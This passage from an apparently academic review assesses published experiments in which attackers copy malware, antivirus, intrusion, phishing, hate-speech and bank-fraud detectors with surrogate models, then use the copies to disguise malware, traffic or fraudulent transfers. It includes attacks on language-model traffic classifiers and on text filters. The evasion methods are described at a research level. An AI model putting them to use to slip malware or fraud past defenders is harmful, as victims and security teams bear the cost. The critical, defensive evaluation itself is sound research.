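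These attackers knew which features the target used. Ali and Eshete (2020), in *Best-Effort Adversarial Approximation of Black-Box Malware Classifiers*, tested how well an attacker could copy a detector without that knowledge. Their first target was a neural network that read a program's raw bytes. They had it label 16,000 programs, converted the programs into images, and retrained the last layer of a pretrained image classifier on those images and labels. The surrogate agreed with the target 82% of the time with one method of drawing the images and 89% with another. A surrogate with the target's own design and features agreed only 80% of the time.

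Those percentages are less impressive than they look, because 83% of the comparison files were malware. If the target was 93% accurate on both kinds of file, a surrogate that flagged every file would have agreed with it on about 78% of them. Ali and Eshete also copied EMBER's classifier, this time using EMBER's own features and 150,000 labelled files, and reached agreement of 86% to 97%. They assumed, without testing any evasions, that attacks that worked on a surrogate with high agreement would also work on the target, but high agreement doesn't guarantee this.

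### MEME

Rigaki and Garcia tested copying a detector and evading it together. Their method, MEME, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In MEME, the agent modifies a Windows program using a fixed list of changes meant to leave it working, and it earns the largest reward when the detector passes the file. The agent learns a general policy for choosing the next change, so it can also disguise malware that was not in its training set.

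The agent first practised on the target for 1,024 queries and received only hard labels. Rigaki and Garcia trained a surrogate on those answers and data from a pool of 200,000 labelled files. The agent practised on the surrogate for 2,048 steps, then on the target for another 1,024 queries. They retrained the surrogate with the new answers for a second round of practice. In total, training took 2,048 queries to the target and 4,096 steps on the surrogate.

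They then tested the policy on 300 other malicious files, allowing up to 15 changes to each, and repeated the experiment with five random splits of the malware. The targets were EMBER's classifier, the two SOREL-20M classifiers and Microsoft Defender, the antivirus built into Windows, run without an internet connection. The average evasion rate ranged from 32% to 73% across targets. EMBER's classifier was generally the easiest to evade and SOREL-20M's neural network the hardest.

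MEME evaded Defender 59% of the time, while random changes from the same list did so 40% of the time. An agent with the same 2,048 queries but no surrogate succeeded more than half the time. Across the four targets, adding the surrogate raised the average evasion rate by 5 to 10 percentage points. That gain is meaningful for an attacker with few queries, but the surrogate accounts for only a small part of the 59% rate against Defender.

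Rigaki and Garcia suggest that random changes did so well because products sometimes rely on simple rules. The age of the malware may also have helped. The files came from the 2018 EMBER collection, so Microsoft had had years to write signatures for them, and a random change can break a signature that matches a file too exactly. The result may therefore reflect how Defender detects old malware more than how it detects new malware.

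The 2,048 queries also exclude those made in the final test, when the agent checked the target's verdict as it modified each file. Against Defender it made an average of 9.48 changes per file, so disguising 300 files could take about 2,800 more queries. Rigaki and Garcia note that an attacker could make all the changes offline and submit each finished file once, but their evasion rates were not measured that way.

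The surrogates agreed with the three research classifiers 97% to 99% of the time, but there is no such figure for Defender. Rigaki and Garcia also estimated how much each feature contributed to a model's verdicts and compared the most important features of each target with those of its surrogate.

| Target | Same verdict | Shared features among the top 10 | Shared features among the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
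| EMBER, decision trees | 97.3% | 90% | 66.3% |
| SOREL-20M, decision trees | 98.9% | 72% | 81% |
| SOREL-20M, neural network | 98.4% | 40% | 30% |

The surrogate for the neural network gave the same verdict as its target on 98.4% of files, but the two shared only four of their ten most important features. Changing a file's features to lower the surrogate's score may therefore do little to a target that relies on other features. The neural network was also the hardest target to evade, as one would expect if the surrogate was a poor guide to it. However, this comparison covers only one target. Every surrogate consisted of decision trees, and Rigaki and Garcia had to estimate importance differently for trees and for the neural network, which may explain some of the mismatch.

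The high agreement may come more from the pool of 200,000 files than from the queries. For the research classifiers, the pool came from the same dataset as the target's training data, and two accurate models trained on similar files will agree on most such files anyway.

### REPLICANT

In *REPLICANT*, a much larger study, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) distinguished between two things an attacker might carry over from a surrogate: a finished disguise and a policy for making disguises. They used 224,965 Android apps from Google Play, about a tenth of them malicious. They split each training year's apps randomly into two halves, then trained surrogates on one and targets on the other. Seven kinds of classifier, three feature sets and two training years gave 1,764 pairs of surrogate and target. The malware to be disguised dated from the year after the target's training data,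 as it would for a detector in use.

Like MEME, REPLICANT trains an agent to choose changes from a fixed set, here additions that should not break the malware. The agent trains only on the surrogate and also learns when a modified app is worth submitting. During the attack, it can submit each app to the target up to 20 times and sees only hard labels. For comparison, McFadden and colleagues had the same agent modify each app until the surrogate classified it as benign, then submitted the final version to the target.

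| How surrogate and target differ | Policy, up to 20 queries per app | Finished disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training data only | 96.6% | 59.4% |
| Type of classifier | 87.4% | 44.7% |
| Set of features | 78.8% | 42.5% |
| Classifier, features and training year | 73.0% | 41.3% |
| Average of all 1,764 pairs | 78.8% | 43.3% |

Finished disguises rely entirely on the surrogate, so the target's operator sees nothing until the attack itself. They succeeded 43.3% of the time, compared with 59.4% for random changes when the attacker could submit each app up to 20 times. The comparison is uneven because the random attacker got feedback and more attempts, but it shows how valuable even a few answers from the target are. The learned policy overtook the finished disguises within three queries on average.

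The surrogate was clearly useful when combined with queries. With the same limit of 20 queries, the learned policy had a success rate 19 percentage points higher than random changes, and it used 7.4 queries per app instead of 10.4. McFadden and colleagues also adapted MEME's agent to Android and gave it the same surrogates and additions. Its success rate was 73.2%. This means that much of REPLICANT's advantage over random changes comes from learning a policy rather than from its particular design.

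These rates apply only to malware that all the classifiers detected before modification. This excluded many apps, because targets trained on apps from 2021 missed an average of 63.8% of the unmodified malware from 2022. An attacker facing such a detector would often do better to write new malware than to rehearse an attack. The results also depended on how the researchers labeled their data. They had counted an app as malicious if at least two antivirus products flagged it. Raising that threshold to four reduced the share of 2022 malware that the targets missed to 46.9% and raised REPLICANT's success rate from 78.8% to 94.1%.

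McFadden and colleagues also used their attack, REPLICANT, to strengthen detectors through adversarial training, in which a defender generates disguised malware, labels it malicious and retrains the detector on it. After 15 rounds, they attacked the detectors with full access to them, which is a harder test than a surrogate attack. REPLICANT succeeded on 9.9% of the malware, and an older attack, which always picks the change that seems most helpful at that moment, succeeded on 16.3%. When the detectors were trained on the older attack's disguises instead, REPLICANT succeeded 62.4% of the time and the older attack 35.6%. McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of REPLICANT's training examples, since an agent that is still learning disguises the same app in many different ways.

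The protection lowered the detectors' F1 score, which combines the share of malware they catch with the share of their alarms that are correct, from 80.4 to 74.8 in the first month of use. A more serious problem was that the detectors were much easier to evade when the attacker had options the defender had not trained on. After McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors using half of the possible additions, REPLICANT evaded them 8.7% of the time when limited to that half and 91.3% when it could use all of them.

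Retraining the detector each month on newly labelled apps, to keep up with new malware, raised its average F1 score over three years from 26.7 to 49.8 but gave little protection against the attack. Adding newly disguised malware at each retraining kept the score at 49.0 and held the surrogate attack's success rate to 0.8%. However, the attacker in this test kept using its original policy, and one that retrained on a newer surrogate would probably succeed more often.

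### Looking harmless and looking normal

Retraining a classifier requires choosing which files a human should inspect. Drift detectors do this by flagging files that differ from the classifier's training data. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested whether malware disguised using a surrogate could get past both a classifier and a drift detector. Their attacker trained surrogates on a tenth of the target's training data and looked for a single set of changes that would disguise any malware. Analysts inspected the 500 most unusual of a month's files, about 8% of the Windows files and 12% of the Android files.

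Larger changes were generally better at fooling the classifier. On Windows data, with a classifier as the surrogate, the smallest changes succeeded 78% of the time and the largest 100%. One drift detector, CADE, measures how far a file is from the centre of each known class. Beyond a certain size, further changes made the malware look less like anything in the training data, and the rate of fooling both the classifier and CADE could fall. It fell less for disguises developed on a surrogate of CADE's own model than for those developed on a surrogate classifier, so an attacker who copied only the classifier was poorly prepared.

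Larger changes often helped against another drift detector, Transcendent, which measures how far a file is from the boundary between malicious and harmless. A file deep on the harmless side therefore looks normal even if it resembles no real program. Whether it helps to go well past the surrogate's boundary thus depends on the defence. Yang and colleagues altered only feature values and gave the attacker the target's feature list. They mainly tested the changes on malware from the target's training set, though they report similar results for later malware.

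### One step or ten

Another experiment examined how far an attacker should refine a disguise on the surrogate. Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, trained a random forest on about 10,000 files from EMBER2018 and a surrogate neural network to imitate its verdicts. They compared two ways of using the surrogate's gradient. The simple method calculates the gradient once and moves every feature by the same amount in the direction that should mislead the surrogate. The iterative method takes ten smaller steps and recalculates the gradient each time.

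Alevcan and colleagues found that the simple method did better than the iterative one at all eight sizes of change they tried. Its best success rate was 52.9%, compared with 45.2% for the iterative method. They conclude that repeated refinement fits the disguise too closely to the surrogate's quirks. This is plausible and agrees with the theory that disguises transfer badly when they depend on chance features of the surrogate's training.

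However, the experiment only weakly supports that explanation. Both methods had the same limit on how far any one feature could move, but the iterative method's total change was about 21% smaller, which may be why it fooled the target less often. Alevcan and colleagues also report a transfer score, which is the success rate on the target divided by the success rate on the surrogate. Those scores imply a success rate on the surrogate of about 66% for both methods at every size of change, yet they describe that rate as rising with the size of the change. If the rate was the same for both methods, the iterative method did not fit the surrogate any better than the simple one.

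The 52.9% figure is the share of all test files, including harmless ones, that the target misclassified after modification, so it is not an evasion rate. The target already misclassified 11.8% before modification. The surrogate was only 74% accurate, and each file was reduced to 30 features. Two of those features both give the number of functions a file offers to other programs, but the attack could raise one and lower the other. Alevcan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not turn the altered numbers back into programs and that their rates are therefore an upper bound.

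### Weaknesses in the design

The six experiments that measured evasion differ a good deal in how much they gave the attacker.

| Experiment | Source of the surrogate's data | Does the attacker know the features? | Success of random changes | What the researchers modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Tan | The target's training programs, or others from the same collection | Yes | Not reported | Feature lists |
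| Rosenberg and colleagues | 70 programs like those in the test, plus synthetic variants | Yes | 50%, against 96% for the attack (one target) | Programs, which they ran again |
| Rigaki and Garcia | Another part of the target's dataset; for Defender, EMBER | Yes, except for Defender | 40%, against 59% (Defender) | Programs |
| McFadden and colleagues | Other apps from the same collection | In some pairs | 59.4%, against 78.8% (all pairs) | Feature lists, using the known effects of real additions |
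| Yang and colleagues | A tenth of the target's training data | Yes | Not reported | Feature lists |
| Alevcan and colleagues | The same sample of EMBER2018 | Yes | Not reported | Feature lists |

Without a random baseline, a high evasion rate may mean only that the target is fragile. Where researchers reported one, random changes succeeded between half and three quarters as often as the full attack. Even with a random baseline, the surrogate can look more useful than it is if the full attack also learns from the target's answers. A better comparison is with an attacker who has the same queries but no surrogate. In Rigaki and Garcia's experiment, the surrogate's advantage over that attacker was 5 to 10 points.

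Knowing the target's features also helps an attacker considerably. In the REPLICANT experiment, finished disguises succeeded 59.4% of the time when surrogate and target used the same features and the same type of classifier, and 42.5% when only the features differed. Hu and Tan argue that an attacker could discover the features by experiment, but they did not test this. *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (2023) notes that Improved MalGAN, a later version of Hu and Tan's method, gave the attacker and the detector different lists of API calls. The result on Defender is better evidence that an attacker can manage without the feature list, since Rigaki and Garcia did not know which features Microsoft uses.

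Randomly splitting one collection between the surrogate and the target can also make the surrogate look better than it would be in practice. Variants of the same malware may end up in both parts, and the files in both were chosen and labelled the same way. A difference in the apps' age seems to matter little, since McFadden and colleagues got the same success rates when they trained the surrogate and the target on apps from different years as when they used apps from one year. But all the apps came from one store and were labelled by one rule, whereas an antivirus company trains on private data that an attacker can only guess at.

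Old datasets cause a different problem. EMBER2018 was eight years old when Alevcan and colleagues used it, and the apps and programs in the drift experiment date from 2020 or earlier. When the detector and the malware are both out of date, the experiment does not show how the detector would perform on recent malware. The age gap between the detector's training data and the malware also affects the result. REPLICANT succeeded on 70.0% of malware from the target's training year and on 95.4% of malware from three years later. Commercial products receive frequent updates, so this ageing should affect them less.

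Some researchers limit the changes an attacker can make to a feature list, to keep the attacks realistic. On Windows data, Yang and colleagues allowed the attacker to alter only 17 of 2,381 features. McFadden and colleagues took a more realistic approach, using additions whose effects on an app's features were already known, but they calculated the results without rebuilding and running every app.

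Modifying real files does not guarantee that the malware still works, either. Rigaki and Garcia removed one type of change after tests showed that it produced invalid programs, but their evasion rate counts any file the target does not detect, whether or not the malware still works. Rosenberg and colleagues used a much stronger check, although it covered only what each program did during a short sandbox run.

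At least one simplification in these experiments makes the attacker's task harder. The research classifiers in the MEME experiment flagged between 0.2% and 1% of harmless files, and those attacked by Rosenberg and colleagues flagged between 0.5% and 1%. A commercial product would use a stricter threshold to flag fewer harmless files, which would also let more disguised malware through.

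## Laboratory experiments on network, phishing and fraud detectors

Someone disguising a malicious program can alter almost any part of the file, as long as the program still works. Network intruders and fraudsters have less freedom, because much of the data a detector uses to judge them comes from other people's computers or from past events. Researchers who simulate these attackers must decide which of the detector's inputs the attacker may change, and their choice can greatly affect the results.

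### What the attacker controls

Many network intrusion detectors classify flow records, each of which summarises one connection between two computers using features such as its duration and the number of bytes sent each way. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026) sorts these features into three groups by how much control an attacker has over them. Attackers directly control what their own machine sends, such as the number of packets. They can influence features that combine many connections, such as the rate of new ones, by changing their behaviour for a while. They cannot control how many bytes the other machine sends back or how long it takes to reply. In RT-IoT2022, a dataset of traffic from connected devices, only 27 of the 83 features are under the attacker's direct control.

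A fake login page often links to the real company's website, which the phisher does not control. *Know Your Phish* (2015) bases part of its detection method on this limit.

In banking, the features also depend on one another. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) explains that a bank combines each transfer with the customer's earlier ones before judging it. The detector may receive the amount, the number of transfers in the past day and the average over the past month. One new transfer changes several of these figures at once, and some combinations are impossible, such as five transfers in the past day but only three in the past week.

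Attackers also get less feedback from these detectors than from malware scanners. A malware scanner gives its verdict to whoever runs it, but an intrusion detector alerts the network's operator, and the intruder may never find out. A bank may block a transfer immediately or have an analyst review it later. Attackers who cannot collect verdicts have to train their surrogates on similar data, and the main experiments below assume that they do.

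### Eight attacks on intrusion detectors

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, September 2026) compared eight ways of using one surrogate. The data were 6.3 million flow records, 18% of them attacks, from a collection that merges several older ones. Alatawi trained a neural network as the surrogate and 14 other detectors as targets, all on the same records. Each of the eight methods altered attack records to fool the surrogate, and Alatawi counted how often each detector classified the altered records as normal.

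Success rates varied greatly with the attack method. Three methods that use the surrogate's gradient had median success rates of 82% to 88% across the detectors. HopSkipJump, which finds the surrogate's boundary using only its classifications, averaged 53%. A version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a small successful change, averaged 47%, and the other three methods generally did worse. Some of the weaker results may be due to stopping close to the surrogate's boundary, but DeepFool, one of the three best methods, also looks for the smallest change. The other two were a one-step gradient method and its many-step version, so repeated refinement did not obviously hurt transfer here, although Alevcan and colleagues thought it did with malware.

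These percentages include attacks that the detectors missed before any alteration, which averaged 13% of the attack records. Alatawi also did not test random changes, so it is unclear how much the surrogate contributed.

The overall success rate against undefended detectors is 41% in the paper's abstract and 56% in its text. The detection rates published for the individual models fit the higher figure. They also imply that LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, missed about a quarter of the altered records, while a random forest missed about 70%. But LightGBM's scores imply that it flagged about 6% of normal traffic, compared with about 1% for the random forest. LightGBM may have caught more of the altered records only because its threshold was looser.

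Alatawi tested three defences:

| Defence | Altered records missed |
|---|---|
| Nine ordinary detectors combined, in three ways | 52% to 60% |
| Single detectors trained on altered records (average) | 25% |
| An ensemble of LightGBM models trained on altered records | 3% |

A combination of nine ordinary detectors, including the surrogate itself, did worse than LightGBM alone. Several of the other detectors shared the surrogate's weaknesses. The ensemble trained on altered records missed none of the altered records produced by seven of the eight methods and 27% of those produced by the other.

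That result is less reassuring than it looks, because the ensemble had trained on more than 800,000 records altered by the same eight methods using the same surrogate. A separate classifier could tell which method had altered a record with 97% accuracy, so each method evidently leaves recognisable traces, which the ensemble may have learned to spot. A ninth method might leave different ones. Android malware detectors that McFadden and colleagues had hardened lost most of their protection when the attacker could make changes that were missing from the detectors' training.

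### How close the copy has to be

Alatawi's surrogate and targets had learned the same task from the same records. In July 2026, Li tested a surrogate that differed more from its targets. The main targets were seven language models that each received a flow as a short text description and replied with a category such as "normal" or "denial of service". The surrogate was an XGBoost boosted-tree model trained on public data. The simulated attacker changed only features it controlled directly and never queried the target.

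Li then replaced the surrogate with two other kinds of model and repeated the attack on eight pairings of language model and dataset. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, had an average success rate of 50.5%, compared with 50.1% for boosted trees and 49.6% for a neural network. The differences were larger against individual language models. Boosted trees succeeded 59% of the time against one, compared with 40% for logistic regression, but only 30% of the time against another, where logistic regression reached 42%. No type of surrogate was reliably best, and an attacker who couldn't query the target could not have known which to choose.

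Li's attack worked much better on the language models than on a conventional neural network, even though the language models agreed with the boosted-tree surrogate less often. They gave the same answer as the surrogate on only 25% to 68% of inputs, compared with 81% to 88% for the neural network. The attack succeeded against the neural network at most 6% of the time on four of the five datasets and 22% of the time on the fifth.

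This suggests that a useful surrogate mainly has to show which features matter and in which direction to change them. As the theory of gradient alignment implies, it can do that without predicting the target's verdicts well. The good result for logistic regression also fits the finding by Demontis and colleagues that attacks built on simple surrogates often transfer best.

However, the language models were also fragile. Li compared guided changes with random changes of the same size against one model on two datasets. Guided changes succeeded 61% of the time on the first dataset and random ones 45%. On the second, the figures were 13% and 9%. When Li presented the same flows in a different text format, random changes did as well as guided ones or better. A crude surrogate may thus be good enough against a target that often changes its answer when any of the numbers change. The experiment provides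 less evidence about sturdier targets. Li also varied only the type of surrogate and trained all three on the same data, so the experiment does not show that an attacker could succeed with poor data.

*NetGuise* (2026) shows that a surrogate as simple as logistic regression is not always enough. The system disguises traffic from censors, and it learns how to reshape the traffic by practising on a surrogate. Disguises developed on two different surrogates were tested against four other classifiers. Against one of these, the disguises succeeded 84.2% of the time when developed on the more capable surrogate and 72.6% when developed on the simpler one. The more capable surrogate did better across all three kinds of traffic tested. Disguises developed on the simpler one did particularly poorly against classifiers built on the Transformer, the architecture behind language models. Perhaps a surrogate's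 gaps matter more when a system practises on it at length.

### Phishing pages and text filters

The evidence on phishing is more limited. *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers* (2020) describes disguises for phishing pages that always evaded Google's phishing page filter. The researchers then tried the disguised pages on a rival product, Bitdefender TrafficLight, and in the best case 81.25% got through. Using one company's existing filter as a surrogate for another's is more realistic than using a pair of laboratory models. However, the result comes from a single product, because the researchers could not automatically collect verdicts from the others they wanted to test.

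The nearest recent experiment on filters that read text concerns hate speech. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), the attacker trains a small language model, BERT or RoBERTa, on a separate dataset to serve as the surrogate, then reworks hateful messages until the surrogate passes them. The targets typically missed 21% to 52% of these messages, fewer than when the attacker worked on the targets directly. A spammer must also preserve a message's meaning, but spam filters can use information about the sender that rewording does not change.

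A spammer has little reason to train a surrogate of a spam filter if a much simpler attack works well enough. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) cites earlier work in which adding a fairly small number of easily identified words got about half of the blocked spam through.

### Bank fraud

Carminati and colleagues assumed that malware or phishing had given a fraudster access to a customer's account and a month of its history. The fraudster sends money to an account the customer has never paid before, so the detector will always register a new recipient. They therefore designed the attack around the only things the fraudster can choose freely, which are the amount and timing of each transfer.

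The surrogate, a random forest, acts as a filter and supplies no gradients. The attacker decides how much to steal per transfer, lists possible times based on when the customer is usually active, and calculates the combined figures that the bank would see for each candidate transfer. The attacker then carries out only the transfers that the surrogate doesn't flag. Carminati and colleagues trained this surrogate on transfers from 2012 and 2013, using features they chose themselves. The target detectors were trained on the same bank's transfers from 2014 and 2015 with different features, and each could flag 1% of transfers, roughly what a bank's staff can inspect.

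The experiment tested three plans, ranging from 20 transfers of €2,500 per victim to five of €15,000. The surrogate approved between 50% and 70% of the planned transfers. The table gives the range of results across the three plans.

| Target | Ordinary frauds detected | Approved transfers missed | Victims for whom the bank caught at least one transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96% | 60–63% | 68–93% |
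| Neural network | 87% | 85–89% | 22–44% |
| XGBoost | 94% | 80–87% | 26–69% |
| Random forest with anomaly detection | 90% | 54–84% | 36–100% |
| Logistic regression | 46% | 98–100% | 0–5% |
| Banksealer, a system in use at the bank | 12% | 75–95% | 6–26% |

The neural network and XGBoost provide better evidence for the method than Banksealer does. They caught around nine in ten ordinary frauds but missed at least 80% of those the surrogate had approved. Banksealer was in use at a real bank, but it detected only 12% of ordinary frauds, so most got past it without the help of a surrogate. Carminati and colleagues kept the settings the bank's analysts had left and could not tune it like the others.

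The last column matters most to a fraudster. The random forest missed more than 60% of approved transfers in two of the plans and exactly 60% in the third, but it usually caught at least one from each victim. More transfers meant more chances of being caught, so the detector exposed 93% of the attacks that used many small transfers and 68% of those that used a few large ones. The fraudster has to evade detection several times in a row, while malware may need to get past a scanner only once. Carminati and colleagues conclude that the risk would make attacking such a detector very unattractive.

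Knowing more about the bank helped attackers surprisingly little unless they knew the detector completely. Attackers with the bank's training data got 57% to 59% of approved transfers past the random forest, and those who knew its features got 52% to 65% through. Those with complete knowledge got every approved transfer through. Partial knowledge may have helped little because attackers could adjust only the amount and time of a transfer, so learning how the bank calculates 30 other figures gave them few new options.

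Carminati and colleagues also tried standard gradient attacks, assuming an insider could enter any combined figures directly. The best of these attacks fooled a neural-network surrogate 99.3% of the time, but only 16.1% of the disguises fooled a random forest trained on the same data with the same features. In a later thesis at the same university, Politecnico di Milano, Biarese likewise found gradient methods much less effective against bank detectors than a method that uses only the detector's verdicts.

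Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a very different result for card payments in *Foe for Fraud*. They disguised payments to fool a logistic regression, and 34 of the 36 that succeeded (94%) also fooled a random forest. Both models were trained on the same dataset, in which 28 of the 30 features are anonymised mixtures of the original payment details. In their published example, the attack changed every feature by 2.2. Nobody making a payment can set those mixtures separately, so the result is weak evidence of what a thief could do.

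Getting the data may be the hardest part for a real fraudster. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) argues that surrogate attacks on card-fraud detectors are extremely hard to carry out because they generally need labelled payments, which criminals can rarely obtain. Carminati and colleagues acknowledge the same obstacle. An attacker who has such data could also use a surrogate to choose victims. In *FRAUDability* (2023), the attacker trains one on data from a similar shop or platform to find customers whose accounts the detector protects poorly. This reduces the problem of partial control, since a thief who cannot change an account's history can look for an account whose history already suits the attack.

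### Whether the altered records could exist

Discarding impossible records only after an attack has finished can make a weak model look almost safe. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect using attacks with full access to the target. In one loan dataset, the monthly instalment has to match the amount, interest rate and term. After an ordinary attack, an average of 3.7 successful records remained once the impossible ones were discarded. When the attack recalculated the instalment after every step and changed only the fields a borrower can influence, 2,832.3 remained.

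With online payments, limiting the attacker's control had the opposite effect. An attack that kept the records valid succeeded 93.7 times on average. When Zeng and colleagues also stopped it from changing fields that a customer cannot influence, the average fell to 4.3. The model relied heavily on information the attacker could not change, which is a good property for a fraud detector.

Neither of the intrusion-detection experiments fully meets this standard. Alatawi let the attack alter flow records without checking that real traffic could produce them. Li kept the attack from changing features an attacker cannot control, but did not make the other features consistent with one another. Some packet counts were fractions, and rounding the whole-number features in one dataset reduced the attack's success rate by about 4% for small changes and by 22% to 26% for larger ones. Neither researcher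 sent altered traffic over a network or checked that the attack would still work. Carminati and colleagues came closer by building individual transfers and calculating the combined figures from them. The customers' transfers were real, but bank experts had helped invent the frauds.

Attacks were also far more common in Li's data than in ordinary network traffic, because Li tested up to 500 records from each category. An operator whose traffic is nearly all harmless could not tolerate a detector that flags 6% of it, as Alatawi's LightGBM model apparently did.

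In Li's results, how well the attack worked also depended heavily on the dataset. The table gives average success rates for the same gradient-based attack developed on the boosted-tree surrogate.

| Dataset | Language models | LightGBM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD (1999) | 29% | 32% | 1% |
| UNSW-NB15 (2015) | 29% | 33% | 6% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 69% | 48% | 22% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 31% | 44% | 4% |
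| RT-IoT2022 | 54% | 8% | 1% |

Language models were about seven times as easy to fool as LightGBM on RT-IoT2022 but harder to fool than LightGBM on HIKARI-2021, so results from either dataset alone would have been misleading. The rates also count every wrong answer as a success, even when the target misclassifies one kind of attack as another. Such an error could still raise an alarm, so the share of attacks that would pass unnoticed may be considerably lower.

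## Experiments on commercial antivirus products

Most of the targets described so far were single models that researchers had trained or downloaded. An antivirus product combines several detection methods, and its vendor reveals very little about them. Researchers have still built surrogates that match the verdicts of such products quite closely, but they have had much less success using the surrogates to get malware past the products themselves.

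### How a product reaches a verdict

Besides applying signatures, heuristics and learned models, an antivirus product may unpack a file (undo the compression or encryption that hides its contents), run it briefly in a simulated computer, and look it up on the vendor's servers. Rigaki and Garcia (2022) explain in *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions* that an attacker has little or no control over these steps. The attacker also doesn't know which features the product uses or which files were used to train its models.

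Steps such as unpacking and server lookups make an antivirus product harder to copy, as do signatures that rarely match. If the product unpacks a file and the surrogate does not, the two classify different contents. A lookup on the vendor's servers may later give a different result for the same file. The attacker also has to work from hard labels, since Rigaki and Garcia knew of no product that reports a confidence score.

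Learned models may also account for a fairly small share of a product's detections. *Breaking the Black Box* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier examination of commercial products in which static checks still provided most of the detection. (This is a different group from the Yang and colleagues who studied drift detectors.) Many static checks look for particular combinations of bytes, which a surrogate that receives only summary statistics about a file cannot represent directly.

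Antivirus products are also slow to test. In *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, Ling, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried their attack with 10,000 malicious files against research classifiers but with only 1,000 against five antivirus products, because the products took much longer to scan each file.

### Disguises developed on a public classifier

*Functionality-Preserving Black-Box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) reports an early test in which researchers designed an attack without using any responses from the products. They disguised 200 malicious programs by adding material from harmless ones, and used EMBER's decision-tree classifier to decide what to add. They submitted the programs to VirusTotal before and after the change, and expected most commercial products to be unaffected.

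Of the 70 engines on the service, an average of 46.6 detected the original files and 34.5 detected the disguised ones. Developing the additions on EMBER's classifier explains only part of this drop, because when Demetrio and colleagues added random data instead, the average still fell to 40.8, almost half of the full drop. The random additions were also smaller, at 50 KB each, while those developed on the classifier averaged at least 356 KB in the main experiments, so larger random additions might have reduced detection further.

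Detection rates for nine leading products varied a great deal:

| Product | Original files detected | With random additions | With additions chosen using EMBER's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product 1 | 93.5% | 85.5% | 30.5% |
| Product 3 | 85.0% | 46.0% | 43.5% |
| Product 5 | 83.5% | 79.0% | 73.0% |
| Product 9 | 67.0% | 54.5% | 16.5% |
| Average of all nine | 82.4% | 70.6% | 53.0% |

The classifier made a large difference against products 1 and 9. Against product 3, random data did nearly as well, and product 5 withstood both fairly well. Demetrio and colleagues suggest that the weaker products use a learned static model as a first line of defence, and some of the vendors say publicly that they do. Such a model might share weaknesses with EMBER's.

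Ling and colleagues avoided VirusTotal because the service strongly advises against using its engines to compare products. Song, Li and colleagues (2020) avoided it in *MAB-Malware* because many vendors retrain their products on the files people submit. Later researchers mostly installed the products on their own machines.

### Copies of research models

Rigaki and Garcia wanted to know whether a surrogate trained on a product's outputs would be more useful to an attacker than a public classifier. They began with three research models (EMBER's classifier and the two released with SOREL-20M) and allowed 25,000 queries to each. Their best surrogates agreed with these models on 97.8%, 99.1% and 98.9% of test files, and the most successful type of surrogate reached its peak after only about 13,000 queries.

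Choosing queries well mattered more than making many of them. A decision-tree surrogate agreed with EMBER's classifier 90.8% of the time when trained on randomly chosen files, and 97.3% when trained on the files it was least certain about. Labelling all 200,000 available files gave only 95.9%. The source of the files also mattered. When Rigaki and Garcia used EMBER's files to copy the SOREL-20M models, the best surrogates trained with 25,000 queries agreed with those models about 96% of the time.

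These figures are less impressive than they look. The most successful surrogate was a neural network that received each file's true label as an input. This is reasonable, since attackers know which of their own files are malicious. But EMBER's classifier labeled 96.5% of the test files correctly, so repeating the true labels would have matched its output equally often. The surrogate improved on that baseline by little more than one percentage point. For the SOREL-20M models, which labeled 98.9% and 98.7% of files correctly, the improvement was about a quarter of a point.

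### Copies of four products

Rigaki and Garcia then tested four antivirus products, which they do not name. All four were among the top scorers in tests of home software and came from vendors that say they use machine learning. Rigaki and Garcia installed each product with its default settings, disconnected it from the internet and had it scan files without running them. The attacker could make up to 4,000 queries. They trained the surrogates on files that first appeared before September 2019 and used later files for the test.

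The best surrogates learned from two sources. One was the product's answers. The other was the public EMBER dataset, whose labels cost no queries.

| Product | Files the product itself got right | Agreement, 4,000 queries plus EMBER | Agreement, about 140,000 queries plus EMBER | Agreement, 4,000 queries without EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.2% | 97.4% | 96.7% | 78.6% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 99.2% | 82.4% |
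| 3 | 99.5% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 82.8% |
| 4 | 96.9% | 96.9% | 97.2% | 78.8% |

The last column is for a network of the same design, with whichever method of choosing queries worked best. Without EMBER, this network did not do much better against product 1 than a surrogate that flagged every file, which would have scored about 70%. With EMBER, agreement rose by 16 to 19 points. Using 35 times as many queries then changed agreement by less than one point.

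These surrogates therefore seem to have learned mostly general information about malware, which they could learn from public data. The first column supports this reading, because the four products were so accurate that repeating the true labels would have scored at least as well as every surrogate trained with 4,000 queries, except on product 4, where it would have scored 0.02 points lower.

### Attacks with the copies

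To test the surrogates, Rigaki and Garcia used GAMMA, developed by Demetrio and colleagues, and MAB, developed by Song and colleagues. Both methods try out changes to a file and keep those that make a model less likely to flag the file as malware. Neither needs a gradient, so both can work on a surrogate, a public classifier or an installed product.

Disguises developed on a product itself got past that product more often than disguises developed on its surrogates. Disguises developed on public classifiers worked about as well as those developed on the surrogates, and with the GAMMA attack, those developed on EMBER's classifier worked slightly better against two of the products. An attacker who had used 4,000 queries to build a surrogate would therefore have gained little or nothing over one who had downloaded a free model.

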